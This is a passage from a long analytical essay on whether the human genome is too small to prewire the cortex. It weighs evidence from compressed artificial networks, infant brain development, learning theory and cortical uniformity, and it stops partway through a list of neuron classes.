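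However, a compression ratio depends on how wasteful the original network was. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) also trained a much simpler digit reader, with no middle layer and only 7,840 weights, that reached 93 percent accuracy. Compared with that network, 1,973 numbers are only a fourfold compression. A middle layer of 80,000 neurons instead of 800 would have raised the ratio almost a hundredfold without making the network more accurate. The low ratios therefore do not show whether a prewired cortex is possible, and higher ones would not either.

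The absolute size of the artificial genome is more informative. At 32 bits each, a common format for such numbers, its 1,973 numbers take up about 8 kilobytes. The constrained part of the human genome, at 83 megabytes, could hold more than 10,000 sets of that size, or about 1,400 of the larger sets for colour pictures. That DNA also has to build the rest of the body, but it seems to have room for many modest prewired skills, in the cortex or elsewhere. Nobody has shown how large a genome must be to prewire adult vision or language, and sorting small pictures into ten categories is much simpler than either.

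These sizes also leave out the information needed to produce the labels. In the model, every neuron has a unique label from the start. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* presents this as efficient, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need 34 digits each. But an embryo also needs rules for making each cell produce the right combination of molecules.

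The training procedure also differs from evolution. In the model, what the phenotype network learns in one round goes back into the genome for the next. The team calls this Lamarckian, after the discredited idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and accepts that it is biologically unrealistic. But it argues that natural selection can have a similar effect by gradually building in behaviours that animals benefit from learning quickly. That is plausible, but the experiment only shows that compact and useful wiring exists for these tasks, not that mutation and selection would find it.

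### Labels from position and cell type

Barabási and colleagues made the role of genes more explicit. Their model computes the weights between two layers as

W = X O Yᵀ,

where each row of *X* lists how strongly one sending neuron expresses each gene, each row of *Y* does the same for a receiving neuron, and *O* gives the effect of each pair of genes on the strength of a connection. Training changes the gene expression and the effects of the pairs, and the model recalculates the weights from them each time.

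The plain version achieved little compression. On the simple digit reader, five genes per neuron gave just over 80 percent accuracy but took half as many numbers as the weights themselves, and full accuracy took 90 percent as many. Most of these numbers recorded each neuron's gene expression separately. So the researchers placed the neurons on a grid and gave each gene a peak somewhere on it, with expression fading with distance from the peak. Each gene then needs two numbers per layer for the position of its peak and one for its width, however many neurons there are. For a network of about 620,000 weights, this version exceeded 80 percent accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression, or about 150 numbers.

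Embryos use gradients of this kind, for instance to connect the retina to the superior colliculus in an orderly map, so position is a realistic source of labels. But the gradients were not essential to the result, because a non-biological method that built the same network's weights from random patterns did about as well. The high compression may mostly reflect how few parameters a network needs to recognize digits.

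The same researchers also trained the rules to produce networks that learn quickly, rather than networks that already work. The task was to tell apart five unfamiliar written characters after seeing one example of each. A network with tenfold compression reached 90.5 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 89.5 percent of an uncompressed one, and a network with thousandfold compression reached 83.2 percent. A short genome can therefore encode the ability to learn quickly as well as a finished skill.

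*Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, a preprint by Lachi, Huang and colleagues from Zador's laboratory, replaces unique neuron labels with cell types. For each pair of types, the genome stores the average connection strength and its spread, and each network draws its connections at random from that distribution. On digits and colour pictures, this method did worse than the deterministic one at mild compression but better at high compression.

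The team also used the method to control a simulated four-legged animal. Performance declined gradually as the number of cell types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16. A hundred networks drawn from one genome varied widely in walking performance, but on average they did better than a single network with every connection set to its average strength.

### Byrnes's argument from random wiring

These networks are a useful comparison for Byrnes's argument from wiring that is random at small scale. The argument concerns pattern separation, in which many small neurons each combine a few incoming signals at random. A few of the combinations will be informative, but they will be different ones each time a brain is wired, so the neurons that receive them have to learn which to use. Byrnes adds that natural selection could not remove the need for this learning by adjusting the initial weights.

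Granule cells are thought to do this in the cerebellum, in part of the hippocampus, and in layer 4, a main input layer, of many areas of the cortex. The conclusion follows if the mixing is thoroughly random, but wiring can be random in detail and still useful, as the networks of Lachi and colleagues show. Their individual connections are random, yet the averages for each pair of cell types are enough for the networks to work untrained. Byrnes claims only local randomness, since some inputs are more likely to mix than others. A neuron further along could in principle use that coarse pattern without learning.

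His reasons for thinking the granule cells' connections are random also vary in strength. The genome is too small to list these connections, but it could still encode a short rule for them. His experimental evidence comes from the fruit fly's learning centre, and he is unsure whether it extends to vertebrates. The argument is fairly persuasive for the cerebellum and hippocampus, but it covers only part of the cortex because some areas lack these granule cells.

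### What the cortex does at birth

If prewired skill is so easy to compress, we might expect evolution to supply plenty of it. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* includes a simple model of survival in which, within several dozen generations, animals with innate skill replace those that have to learn everything. But the paper also points out that this does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

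The cortex may have almost no control over a newborn's behaviour. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that it cannot direct movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and the brainstem produces them instead. In kittens younger than 60 days, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex causes movement at only 5 percent of the sites tested, compared with about 67 percent a month later. In young rats, neurons in the motor cortex fire after a limb moves, so they are sensing the movement rather than causing it.

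Nobody can repeat these experiments on human infants, but strokes provide similar evidence. A stroke in the adult cortex often causes immediate paralysis, whereas a similar one around the time of birth causes no detectable movement problem until the child is at least six months old. However, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex makes newborns move. Blumberg and Adolph reply that a working connection does not show that the cortex is using it.

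Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) point out in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* how organised the infant cortex already is. In scans of babies six months old or younger, language, social cues and complex images activate much the same networks as in adults. They suggest that the cortex influences behaviour from the start, weakly at first and gradually more strongly. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the data, and say that Blumberg and Adolph's view does too.

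Neither account settles step 2. Organised responses at six months could be learned, since Byrnes estimates that even a three-month-old has been awake for four million seconds. If the newborn cortex contributes nothing to behaviour, it could be learning from scratch, or its inherited wiring could still be maturing on a timetable, as teeth come through without practice. The cortex could also contain useful circuits at birth that can't yet reach the muscles.

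### Animals that walk early, and animals without a cortex

The colts in Zador's example certainly need innate circuits to walk so soon after birth, but those circuits need not be in the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph report that brainstem networks are enough for complex posture and locomotion in rats for at least the first three to four weeks, and the spinal cord has its own circuits for alternating the limbs. A colt is also far more mature at birth than a rat pup, so its cortex may have had time to learn from its movements in the womb. Silencing a newborn colt's cortex would show whether it needs its cortex to walk.

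Fish provide cleaner evidence that wiring can work without any learning. Lachi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers blocked all neuronal activity in developing fish. The fish could swim and respond to what they saw as soon as activity returned. But fish have no six-layered cortex, so this supports the existence of innate circuits in general, not specifically in the cortex.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review, reports that rats still eat, groom, swim, fight and mate after surgery to remove nearly all of their neocortex (the six-layered part of the cortex), though often at the wrong time or place. This agrees with Byrnes's division of the brain. The evidence is strongest when the surgery takes place soon after birth, because an adult's cortex might already have trained the regions that remain. But it doesn't show whether the missing cortex was prewired,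 because the remaining regions would have to work without it either way.

*Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* describes monkeys that had one hemisphere removed, some in infancy and some as adults. They behaved normally in their social groups but picked up food with their mouths instead of the right hand. Because half the cortex remained, this is weaker evidence about what the cortex inherits.

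### Monkeys that had never seen a face

The best test of inherited content in the cortex concerns faces. Adult monkeys have patches in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, that respond much more to faces than to other things. Faces matter to monkeys from birth, so it would make sense for a genome to specify these patches.

Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised macaques from birth without letting them see faces. The carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* recounts that brain scans after a year showed no face patches. The animals had seen hands, bodies and scenes, and patches for these had formed in their normal places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

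Monkeys raised normally also lack face patches at first, so that result is unlikely to mean that the patches exist at birth and waste away without use. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants that lived with their mothers and saw faces constantly, scanning two of them often from the age of ten days. Face patches did not appear until about 200 days, according to *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*.

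The last of these studies also found that the visual areas of newborn monkeys, including those in the inferior temporal cortex, are already laid out in maps of the visual field, with neighbouring points in the cortex corresponding to neighbouring points in view. The patches for particular categories later form in consistent places within this layout. So step 2 appears to be right for faces, because the genome supplies the map in which experience then produces the selectivity.

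Zador cites monkeys that prefer faces the first time they see them. This preference does not require a prewired cortex if it comes from below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph endorse a similar proposal for human newborns, in which the cortex later builds on the preference.

### Activity before birth

Developing brains produce their own input, so learning doesn't always need experience of the world, as the contrast between wiring and learning assumes it does. An eight-day-old rat pup's limbs and whiskers twitch hundreds of thousands of times a day during sleep. Blumberg and Adolph report that each twitch sends a pulse of sensation to the cortex. The motor cortex first forms a map of the body, and the map of movements that develops there weeks later lines up with it. In the visual system, spontaneous activity refines connections before the eyes open.

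If the genome specifies both the twitches and a learning rule that turns them into a body map, the map is both learned and innate, like the song of Byrnes's imagined bird. The twitches and the learning rule together are a short program for the map. A cortex that learns from scratch could look identical at birth to a prewired one.

Experiments that block spontaneous activity can separate the two. Barabási and colleagues cite work on ferrets in which neurons in the visual cortex came to respond most strongly to lines of a particular orientation before the eyes opened, even when researchers had silenced this activity. This is evidence against the strictest form of step 2, because some fairly specific responses in the cortex seem to need neither sight nor spontaneous activity. However, detecting a line's orientation is much simpler than recognising a face.

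### Evolution as pretraining

The human genome is too small for "evolutionary pretraining", a phrase some of Byrnes's opponents use, to be literally true. The phrase compares the cortex to an AI model that developers train on a large body of general data before they adapt it to a particular job. Developers start that adaptation with all of the pretrained model's weights. The cortex has 150 trillion synapses, but the whole genome can hold only about 190 million 32-bit numbers, and its constrained part about 20 million. The comparison can still hold loosely if evolution passes on a compressed summary that development expands into rough initial weights. The networks in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* start this way.

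The evidence favours this version more for the early stages of vision than for the later ones. In the artificial networks, early layers transferred well to a new task, but the last layers hindered transfer. In monkeys, maps of the visual field are present at birth, while face patches take months to form and require experience of seeing faces. A lineage that meets different objects in different generations would gain most from inheriting wiring for the features that all images share.

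Byrnes can accept the maps as architecture. He would have more trouble with the ferrets' preference for orientation if it turned out to help a newborn animal see. The most direct test would be to repeat the fish experiment in a mammal by silencing the cortex throughout development and measuring what it can do in the first moments after activity returns.

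## Whether a limited genome implies a simple learning rule

Step 3 claims that the learning rule is compact. This does not follow from step 2, even if the cortex does acquire nearly all of its detailed content by learning, because Byrnes's 50,000 different algorithms could all learn from scratch. The genome's 775 megabytes limit the length of the rule, but the limit is so generous that the case for a simple rule has to rest on other arguments.

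### Three meanings of "simple"

A rule can be simple because it takes few bits to write down, because it is based on few principles, or because people find it easy to understand. It can be simple in one of these senses but not another. A telephone directory takes many bits, but it follows one principle and anybody can use it. If a programmer deletes the comments from a program and shortens every name to one letter, the program takes fewer bits but becomes much harder to read.

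Genome size limits only how many bits of information the genome can hold, while reverse-engineering the cortex depends more on what its principles are and whether anyone can understand them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people need a compact description of a system to feel that they understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. A few screens of code can train a network to play Go at championship level, but Lillicrap and Kording could not say how the trained network chose one move over another.

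Lillicrap and Kording expect the brain to be similar. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. Babies don't know these facts, and they can't be derived from a general principle. A trained cortex therefore cannot have a very short description, however simple its learning rule is. They conjecture that the rules of development and learning are far easier to understand than the trained cortex.

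### Room for a million lines

The genome's 6.2 billion bits would make a very long program. According to Lillicrap and Kording, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. At 80 characters a line, 100 lines take up 8 kilobytes. The constrained part of the genome is 83 megabytes, enough for about 10,000 programs of that length.

The table divides this space in the genome by three possible numbers of cortical algorithms: one, 180 (one for each area in a map by Glasser and colleagues that Byrnes cites), and 50,000 (Byrnes's hypothetical number).

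| Number of algorithms | Lines for each, from the constrained DNA | Lines for each, from the whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,040,000 | 9,700,000 |
| 180 | 5,800 | 54,000 |
| 50,000 | 21 | 190 |

These figures are too high, since the same DNA has to build the rest of the body. But even if only 1 percent of the constrained part were available for the cortex's learning rule, the rule could still be more than 10,000 lines long. If the whole genome were divided among the 50,000 algorithms, each would still have more space than the object recogniser needs.

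The comparison is rough because different systems interpret computer code and DNA. The 100 lines call on large software libraries, so one command can multiply two tables of numbers, and DNA similarly relies on the cell. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands before the genome would be too small to hold a long rule.

### General learning and general regularities

Byrnes has a better argument, which does not depend on the genome. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he says that algorithms that learn from scratch more or less have to be simple, because they can rely only on regularities that hold almost everywhere. For example, patterns tend to recur and are often limited in space and time, and many things consist of smaller things.

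A learner certainly needs some assumption like this. In 1996, David Wolpert proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which shows that if every possible way of sorting cases into two classes is equally likely, all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, getting half of them right on average. This is because almost all of those ways of sorting have no pattern. At most about two in a million random strings of bits have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

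Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are different, since trained networks can greatly compress the labels in many ordinary data sets. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, one for each row, with one pixel for each entry. Networks designed for photographs learned from these images, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of a sequence of numbers. A short program can evidently have a bias towards simple patterns that is useful in many fields.

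One of the formulas that Goldblum and colleagues use explains why the preference helps:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here *h* is the learner's solution, R̂ is its error rate on the *n* training examples, and R is its error rate on new cases. *K* is the description length of the solution, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and a 1 percent chance of failure, the error rate of a 1,000-bit solution can be at most about 8 percentage points higher on new cases than in training. For a 10,000-bit solution, the limit is about 26 points.

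But *K* measures the complexity of the solution, not of the learner. A long and complicated learner could also prefer short solutions. Goldblum and colleagues discuss a learner that tries many different models, tests each on held-out data, and keeps the best. They find this works well even when the number of models is large. Such a learner is general because its designers have put many specialised methods into it, so Byrnes's phrase "have to be simple" is too strong.

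A theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, points the other way altogether. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next digit in a string of ones and zeros. Take any such predictor and build a string by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet the string has a short description, namely the predictor plus the instruction to write the opposite. So every predictor fails on some string that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor *p* can learn every string with a description of up to *n* bits, then

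K(p) > n − c,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must be very complex.

This does not refute Byrnes, because no animal needs to learn every possible string. Legg also shows that very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex strings. For example, a predictor that always predicts zero will eventually be right about any string that ends in endless zeros, however irregular its beginning. So whether a simple learner is good enough depends on which patterns the world contains, and the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that those patterns suit simple learners fairly well.

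However, Legg allows his predictors unlimited data and computing time, which a young animal lacks. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, see no reason to assume that a generic algorithm would learn the precise things humans need to know, in the order they need them. General regularities may be enough to learn almost anything eventually, but an animal may need more specific help to learn soon enough to recognise a parent or avoid a cliff edge.

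### An invention that evolution could not foresee

Byrnes also points out that human brains invented quantum mechanics, though nothing in the lives of early humans resembled it. He can imagine how an algorithm based on simple, general principles could eventually do this, but not how a mass of special-purpose mechanisms could.

This is a good argument against the idea that the cortex consists only of separate adaptations for tasks such as tracking prey or judging faces, each useless for anything else. It is less effective against the idea that the cortex uses an algorithm that is general but long. The sorting routine in a standard software library can be much longer than a textbook version because it has special provisions for short or nearly sorted lists, but it can still sort any list. The cortex could likewise have many special provisions for saving energy, coping with noise or learning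 quickly, none of them tied to a particular subject.

Quantum mechanics was also the work of a community. In his interview with Marblestone, Patel brought up research by Joseph Henrich and others on discoveries that no individual could plausibly have made alone, such as a ten-step procedure that makes a poisonous bean edible. Societies make these discoveries by trial and error over generations. Marblestone replied that simple algorithms, including evolution, can perhaps reach anything if they run for long enough. Physicists likewise inherited centuries of mathematics and experiment. Each of them still had to master ideas unlike anything in the ancestral environment, so the cortex must be able to learn in a fairly general way, though this is weaker evidence that its learning rule is short.

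### The rapid growth of the human cortex

A third argument comes from evolution. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, the cortex of the human lineage doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only 6 million years, or 240,000 generations of 25 years each. Chen and Macosko attribute this growth to progenitor cells, which divide to produce neurons, making more copies of the existing design. If every progenitor divided once more before its descendants became neurons, the number of neurons would roughly double, and such a change could need very little new information.

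Marblestone similarly told Patel that a tiny number of genes accounts for the differences between humans and chimpanzees, including those in the cortex and in social instincts. He was speaking loosely, and when Patel asked how many DNA bases it takes to specify the innate circuits, he said he did not know. Patel also mentioned Herculano-Houzel's finding that the number of neurons rises faster with brain weight in primates than in rodents, which could mean that the cortex itself improved. Marblestone accepted that its folding, architecture or neuron properties might have changed, but he leans towards thinking that most of the potential for language was already there and that new social instincts gave the brain more use for it.

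Even if the expansion took only a handful of mutations, that would not show that the cortex is simple, because the instruction to print a second copy is as short for an encyclopedia as for a leaflet. The cortex also had a long time to become complex before the expansion. Marblestone and colleagues write that the brain's learning algorithms have been evolving for a couple of hundred million years, and 6 million years is about 3 percent of that.

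The fast growth suggests that the rule still works when the cortex gets bigger. That would be surprising if the rule had thousands of parts that each had to be adjusted separately to the number of neurons. So the argument modestly supports the idea that the rule has few principles, but it is hardly evidence that the rule can be specified in few bits.

### Short programs that learn a great deal

Artificial networks provide the most direct evidence that a short rule can achieve a lot. Engineers used to write separate programs for analysing images and for sorting documents by topic, with features designed by hand for each. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks replaced these programs, and how a single design, the transformer, then took over most of the tasks. Large language models are transformers, and they learn the rules of grammar and the facts of geography from data, without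 anyone writing these into the training code.

Such systems prove that a compact rule can produce wide competence, but not that the cortex uses one, because two systems can reach similar abilities by different means. The brain and language models also learn under different conditions, since a child encounters far less text than a language model does. Patel opened his interview by asking how the brain learns so much when language models need so much more data, and that question needs an answer however their abilities compare.

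Marblestone mentioned several possible answers, which put the extra information in different places. One is that the cortex learns by a different rule, which might be just as short as a language model's. An area of the cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Another is that the brain has a more elaborate architecture. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao has ideas for vision systems with built-in assumptions that surfaces bound objects and that one object can hide another, so that they need less training. Marblestone himself suspects that the brain has better teaching signals.

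The success of artificial networks does not show which of these is correct, because plentiful data can make up for a lack of innate knowledge. It shows that a short program is enough when the data are nearly unlimited. An animal that has to learn from a few months of experience might need a longer one.

### Learning in living tissue

The argument for a complex rule starts from credit assignment, a problem in all large networks. When a network produces an error, some of its connections contributed more than others, and the learning rule must identify which ones to change. Marblestone and colleagues describe the simplest solution, the "twiddle" algorithm, which changes one weight slightly, checks whether the result improves, and keeps or reverses the change. This is far too slow for the cortex. At one synapse per second, a single pass through its 150 trillion synapses would take nearly five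 million years.

Artificial networks use backpropagation instead, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output and calculates in one pass how much each weight contributed. The principle fits in a few equations, but neurons have trouble following it. An axon carries signals in one direction, so errors need another route back, and the standard equations require the connections on that route to match the strengths of the forward ones. Byrnes considers learning in a single layer easy for biological neurons, but learning through several layers complicated at best. He thinks that random mixing by granule cells may have evolved because it provides some of the benefit of a second layer without that complication.

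Marblestone and colleagues are more hopeful and review many circuits that could approximate backpropagation. In some artificial networks, even random connections can carry the errors back well enough. But they doubt that the brain uses only one method. They suggest that some structures have prewired circuits, while others use local rules, such as strengthening a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. Some rules depend on the exact timing of the pulses, and others on computation in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its synapses, so a single cell may do some of the computation of a small network. Learning might also happen at several scales at once, slowly across the whole brain and faster within an area or a cell.

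Defenders of a simple rule can reply that much of this is implementation. Byrnes points out that the same molecular mechanism could change synapses as part of a learning algorithm in one brain area and as part of a counter of won fights in another. Molecules are therefore a poor guide to algorithms. Different mechanisms could also carry out the same algorithm, just as one program can run on two very different computers.

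The reply is reasonable, but someone has to check it case by case. If a simulation replaced some complicated synaptic chemistry with one line of arithmetic and still learned as well as before, the chemistry would be an implementation detail. If it learned more slowly or failed to learn, the chemistry would be part of the rule. No one can run the full test until there is a working model of the cortex to simplify.

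The reply also has different consequences for different meanings of "simple". An engineer can write a single command without specifying the machinery that carries errors backwards, but the genome has to specify the proteins and cells that do this. A learning rule that takes only a short computer program could therefore require a long stretch of DNA. That would support step 7, which is about engineers, but not step 6, which is about where the genome's information goes.

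Another reply is that cortical areas differ only in their tuning. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* interprets their modest differences as adjustments of hyperparameters and architecture. Tuning still takes information. If each of the 180 areas had 100 settings of 32 bits, the settings would take up 72 kilobytes, nine times as much as the program that learns to recognise objects. Such a cortex would follow few principles but need many stored settings. Byrnes admits that the architecture and hyperparameters may be complicated, but he thinks that human intelligence does not need all of that detail, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

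### Genetic variants that act in the cortex

Genetic studies of mental illness might seem to count against the idea that the genome specifies little in the cortex. In genome-wide association studies, researchers compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a particular condition. Chen and Macosko report that the inherited risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder falls mainly on two kinds of neuron in the learning subsystem: pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and medium spiny neurons of the striatum. If the steering subsystem has most of the inherited detail, one might expect more of the risk to fall there.

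But the number of variants that act in a cell is a poor measure of how long its specification is. A mistake in a short piece of code that a program runs thousands of times can do more damage than a mistake in a long section it rarely runs. Pyramidal neurons are abundant throughout the cortex, so a variant that slightly changes them could affect perception, planning and memory at once. The results also concern the risk of two illnesses, not the genetics of learning ability.

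The variants do show that inherited differences in cortical neurons affect the mind. This fits a learning system with many settings that natural selection has to keep within bounds, even if the rule itself is short. Treatment further complicates the interpretation, because most drugs for these disorders act on dopamine, serotonin and similar signals, which Chen and Macosko regard as outputs of the steering subsystem.

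### Many cost functions

The complexity might lie more in what the brain learns to do than in how it learns. A cost function measures how badly a network is doing, and the learning rule adjusts the network to reduce it. For the spam filter, it could be the number of messages put in the wrong folder. Many artificial networks have a single, mathematically simple cost function for the whole system. Marblestone and colleagues propose that the brain has many, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up.

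*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* describes a hypothetical brain area that first learns to detect faces with the help of a crude test, such as looking for two dots above a line. Later, it uses signals about social reward from other regions to learn to tell important expressions apart. The paper's example from nature is the duckling, which memorises what its parent looks like and then uses that memory to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. At each stage, what the animal has already learned reduces the data it needs to learn the next thing. The paper also cites some support from work on artificial networks, in which the best results came from complicated training schedules that differed between parts of a network.

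Keeping the cost functions separate from the learning rule would have an evolutionary advantage. An improvement to a shared rule would benefit the entire cortex, and a change to one area's cost function could improve that area without disturbing the rest. Marblestone and colleagues suggest two ways the brain might achieve this separation. The six-layered cortex could be a common learning mechanism that receives a different cost function as an additional input in each area. Or each local circuit could contain some wiring that is the same everywhere and implements the learning rule, and some that varies and determines the cost function.

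They present all this as a hypothesis, and their conclusion gives little support to the idea of a single compact learning rule. They propose many cost functions, many specialised structures and potentially many learning mechanisms. They compare their view to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence through the cooperation of many specialised parts.

Marblestone had shifted his emphasis by the time he spoke to Patel. He now expected a compact learning rule and architecture, and suspected that evolution had put "a lot of complexity" into cost functions that switch on in different areas at different stages of development. He called this a personal hunch. If each cost function took one line of code, as Patel suggested, a thousand of them at 80 characters a line would take up 80 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the constrained DNA. The genome has room for far more, so its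 size doesn't show that either the cost functions or the learning rule is brief.

Marblestone also explained how a short innate specification could cover things that evolution never encountered. He takes the idea from Byrnes:

1. Innate circuits make an animal flinch at something that moves like a spider.
2. A part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
3. This predictor receives its input from the cortex, which has learned concepts such as "spider".
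4. The predictor comes to respond to anything that tends to precede the flinch, and in a human that can include the word "spider".

The genome only has to specify the flinch, the predictor and the connection between them. Learning supplies the other connections, including those to words that did not exist when the flinch evolved. If this is right, a long list of human fears and desires could come from a much shorter list of innate triggers.

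How well the many-cost-functions hypothesis fits the seven steps depends on where the brain computes the cost functions. If the hypothalamus and brainstem supply most of them, the cortex can have a simple learning rule while the brain as a whole remains complex, as the argument requires. But Marblestone and colleagues also consider cost functions inside the cortex. Neurons might measure how well they predict their inputs, and some cortical circuits might compute cost functions for others. A cost function could also be implicit in how a particular kind of synapse changes, which would make it hard to separate from the learning rule. Each cost function inside the cortex would add to the cortex's share of inherited detail.

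Telling these possibilities apart is difficult, because two areas can also differ in their inputs or for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* proposes observing how synapses change and inferring the cost function that would explain the changes. It also proposes tracing the teaching signals themselves. Researchers had begun doing this in the fruit fly, where twenty types of dopamine neuron reach separate compartments of the learning centre and train each to classify odours in its own way.

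## How uniform the cortex is

Step 3 depends on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm with different inputs and settings. If each area had its own learning rule, the whole cortex would need a long specification even if each rule were short.

People who call the cortex uniform may be making any of three claims. The anatomical claim is that every area contains the same kinds of cell, in the same layers and with the same connections. The developmental claim is that the embryo builds every area with the same programme of cell division and gene activity. The computational claim, which step 3 relies on, is that every area learns and processes signals in the same way. Experimenters can count cells and watch an embryo grow, but nobody has yet directly observed the algorithm that a piece of cortex uses, so the case for a common algorithm is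 mostly an inference from anatomy and development.

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes expects that a researcher who thoroughly understood one six-layered area would be well on the way to understanding any other part of the cortex. He accepts that areas differ in their number of layers, the shape of their neurons and their connections, and compares this to a single algorithm with different hyperparameters, architecture and cost functions in different places. This version of the computational claim is easier to defend than strict sameness, but it is imprecise, since "well on the way" could mean half of the work or nine tenths of it.

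Byrnes also uses uniformity to support step 2. The adult cortex handles vision, movement, language and planning. If similar algorithms do all of this, the differences between areas most plausibly come from what each area has learned from its own inputs and teaching signals.

### Mountcastle's column

Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, contributed most to the hypothesis. In 1957, he described lowering a fine electrode into the part of a cat's cortex that processes touch. Most of the neurons along a path straight down responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the movement of a joint. Neurons a short distance to the side could respond to a different kind. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex, where neurons above and below one another respond most strongly to lines of the same orientation.

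In a 1978 essay, *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*, Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of a vertical unit, the column, which processes its inputs in much the same way everywhere. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because of what it connects to, rather than because its columns work differently from those in other areas.

The recordings alone don't establish his conclusion. They show that neurons in a column deal with the same subject matter, which would also be true if columns in different areas processed their subject matter in quite different ways.

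### Neurons under a patch of surface

If columns are copies, they should contain similar numbers of neurons. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, tested this in five species. In slices 25 micrometres thick, they counted every neuron in a strip 30 micrometres wide, running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter, the layer of fibres beneath it. They chose that width partly because the simplest functional column is about as wide. Other researchers often call the result the number of neurons per column, although the strip has no visible boundary.

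| Species | Five areas outside the primary visual cortex (lowest and highest average) | Primary visual cortex (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 105–112 | 112 |
| Rat | 104–108 | 108 |
| Cat | 104–114 | 110 |
| Macaque | 109–115 | 268 |
| Human | 102–108 | 259 |

The five areas deal with movement, touch, hearing and more complex functions. A human's cortex is thicker than a mouse's, but its neurons are further apart, so a strip contains about the same number in both. The clear exception is the primary visual cortex of primates, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which has about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as the other areas. The primary visual cortex of the tree shrew, a small relative of the primates, is in between. It has about 193 neurons per strip in the part that serves both eyes and the usual 110 in the part that serves one eye.

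An accident provided a check on the method. Rockel and colleagues counted only about 170 neurons per strip in one macaque's visual cortex, instead of 270. They then discovered that someone had cut the slices 15 micrometres thick instead of 25, which should have reduced the count to about 160.

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing whole cortices instead of selected strips. Across nine primate species and the tree shrew, the number of neurons under a square millimetre of surface varied about threefold. The denser visual cortex cannot explain this variation. If it has 2.5 times as many neurons per square millimetre as the rest of the cortex, even a cortex made entirely of visual cortex would have only 2.5 times the usual number.

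In *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, Carlo and Stevens (2013) repeated the original experiment with modern stereology, a way of sampling tissue that avoids counting a cell twice when the knife cuts through it. They examined four areas in mice, rats, cats and monkeys, and confirmed the original counts.

Rockel and colleagues appear to have counted correctly, but in only a few places. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* contrasts their six sites with 141 samples from a baboon. It describes an orderly change in neuron number across the whole cortex, which would be easy to miss with six sites. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* divides human grey matter into two zones with different distributions of neurons.

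The mouse data conflict more directly with the original claim, since the mouse was one of the original five species. If the number of neurons per square millimetre were constant, an area's surface would predict its number of neurons almost perfectly. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* found that surface accounts for only about 54 percent of the variation between areas. Outside the visual areas, volume predicts the number of neurons much better than surface does, which implies that thicker cortex has more neurons beneath each square millimetre. A constant number therefore describes the whole cortex poorly, although it fits some well-studied sites.

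Much of this dispute does not matter for step 3. An engineer can double the width of every layer in an artificial network without changing the learning rule, or use two different rules in networks of the same size. If the number had been constant everywhere, the most likely explanation would have been that progenitor cells divide in the same way throughout the cortex, which would support the developmental claim.

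### One circuit with different settings

How neurons connect is closer to the algorithm than how many there are. Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, review what researchers had found out about the connections, mainly in the sensory and motor cortex of rodents. They divide the excitatory neurons, which make up at least 80 percent of the total, into three broad classes by where their axons go:

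- Neurons of one class connect only to other parts of the cortex and to neighbouring structures such as the striatum.
- Large neurons in layer 5 reach the brainstem and spinal cord.
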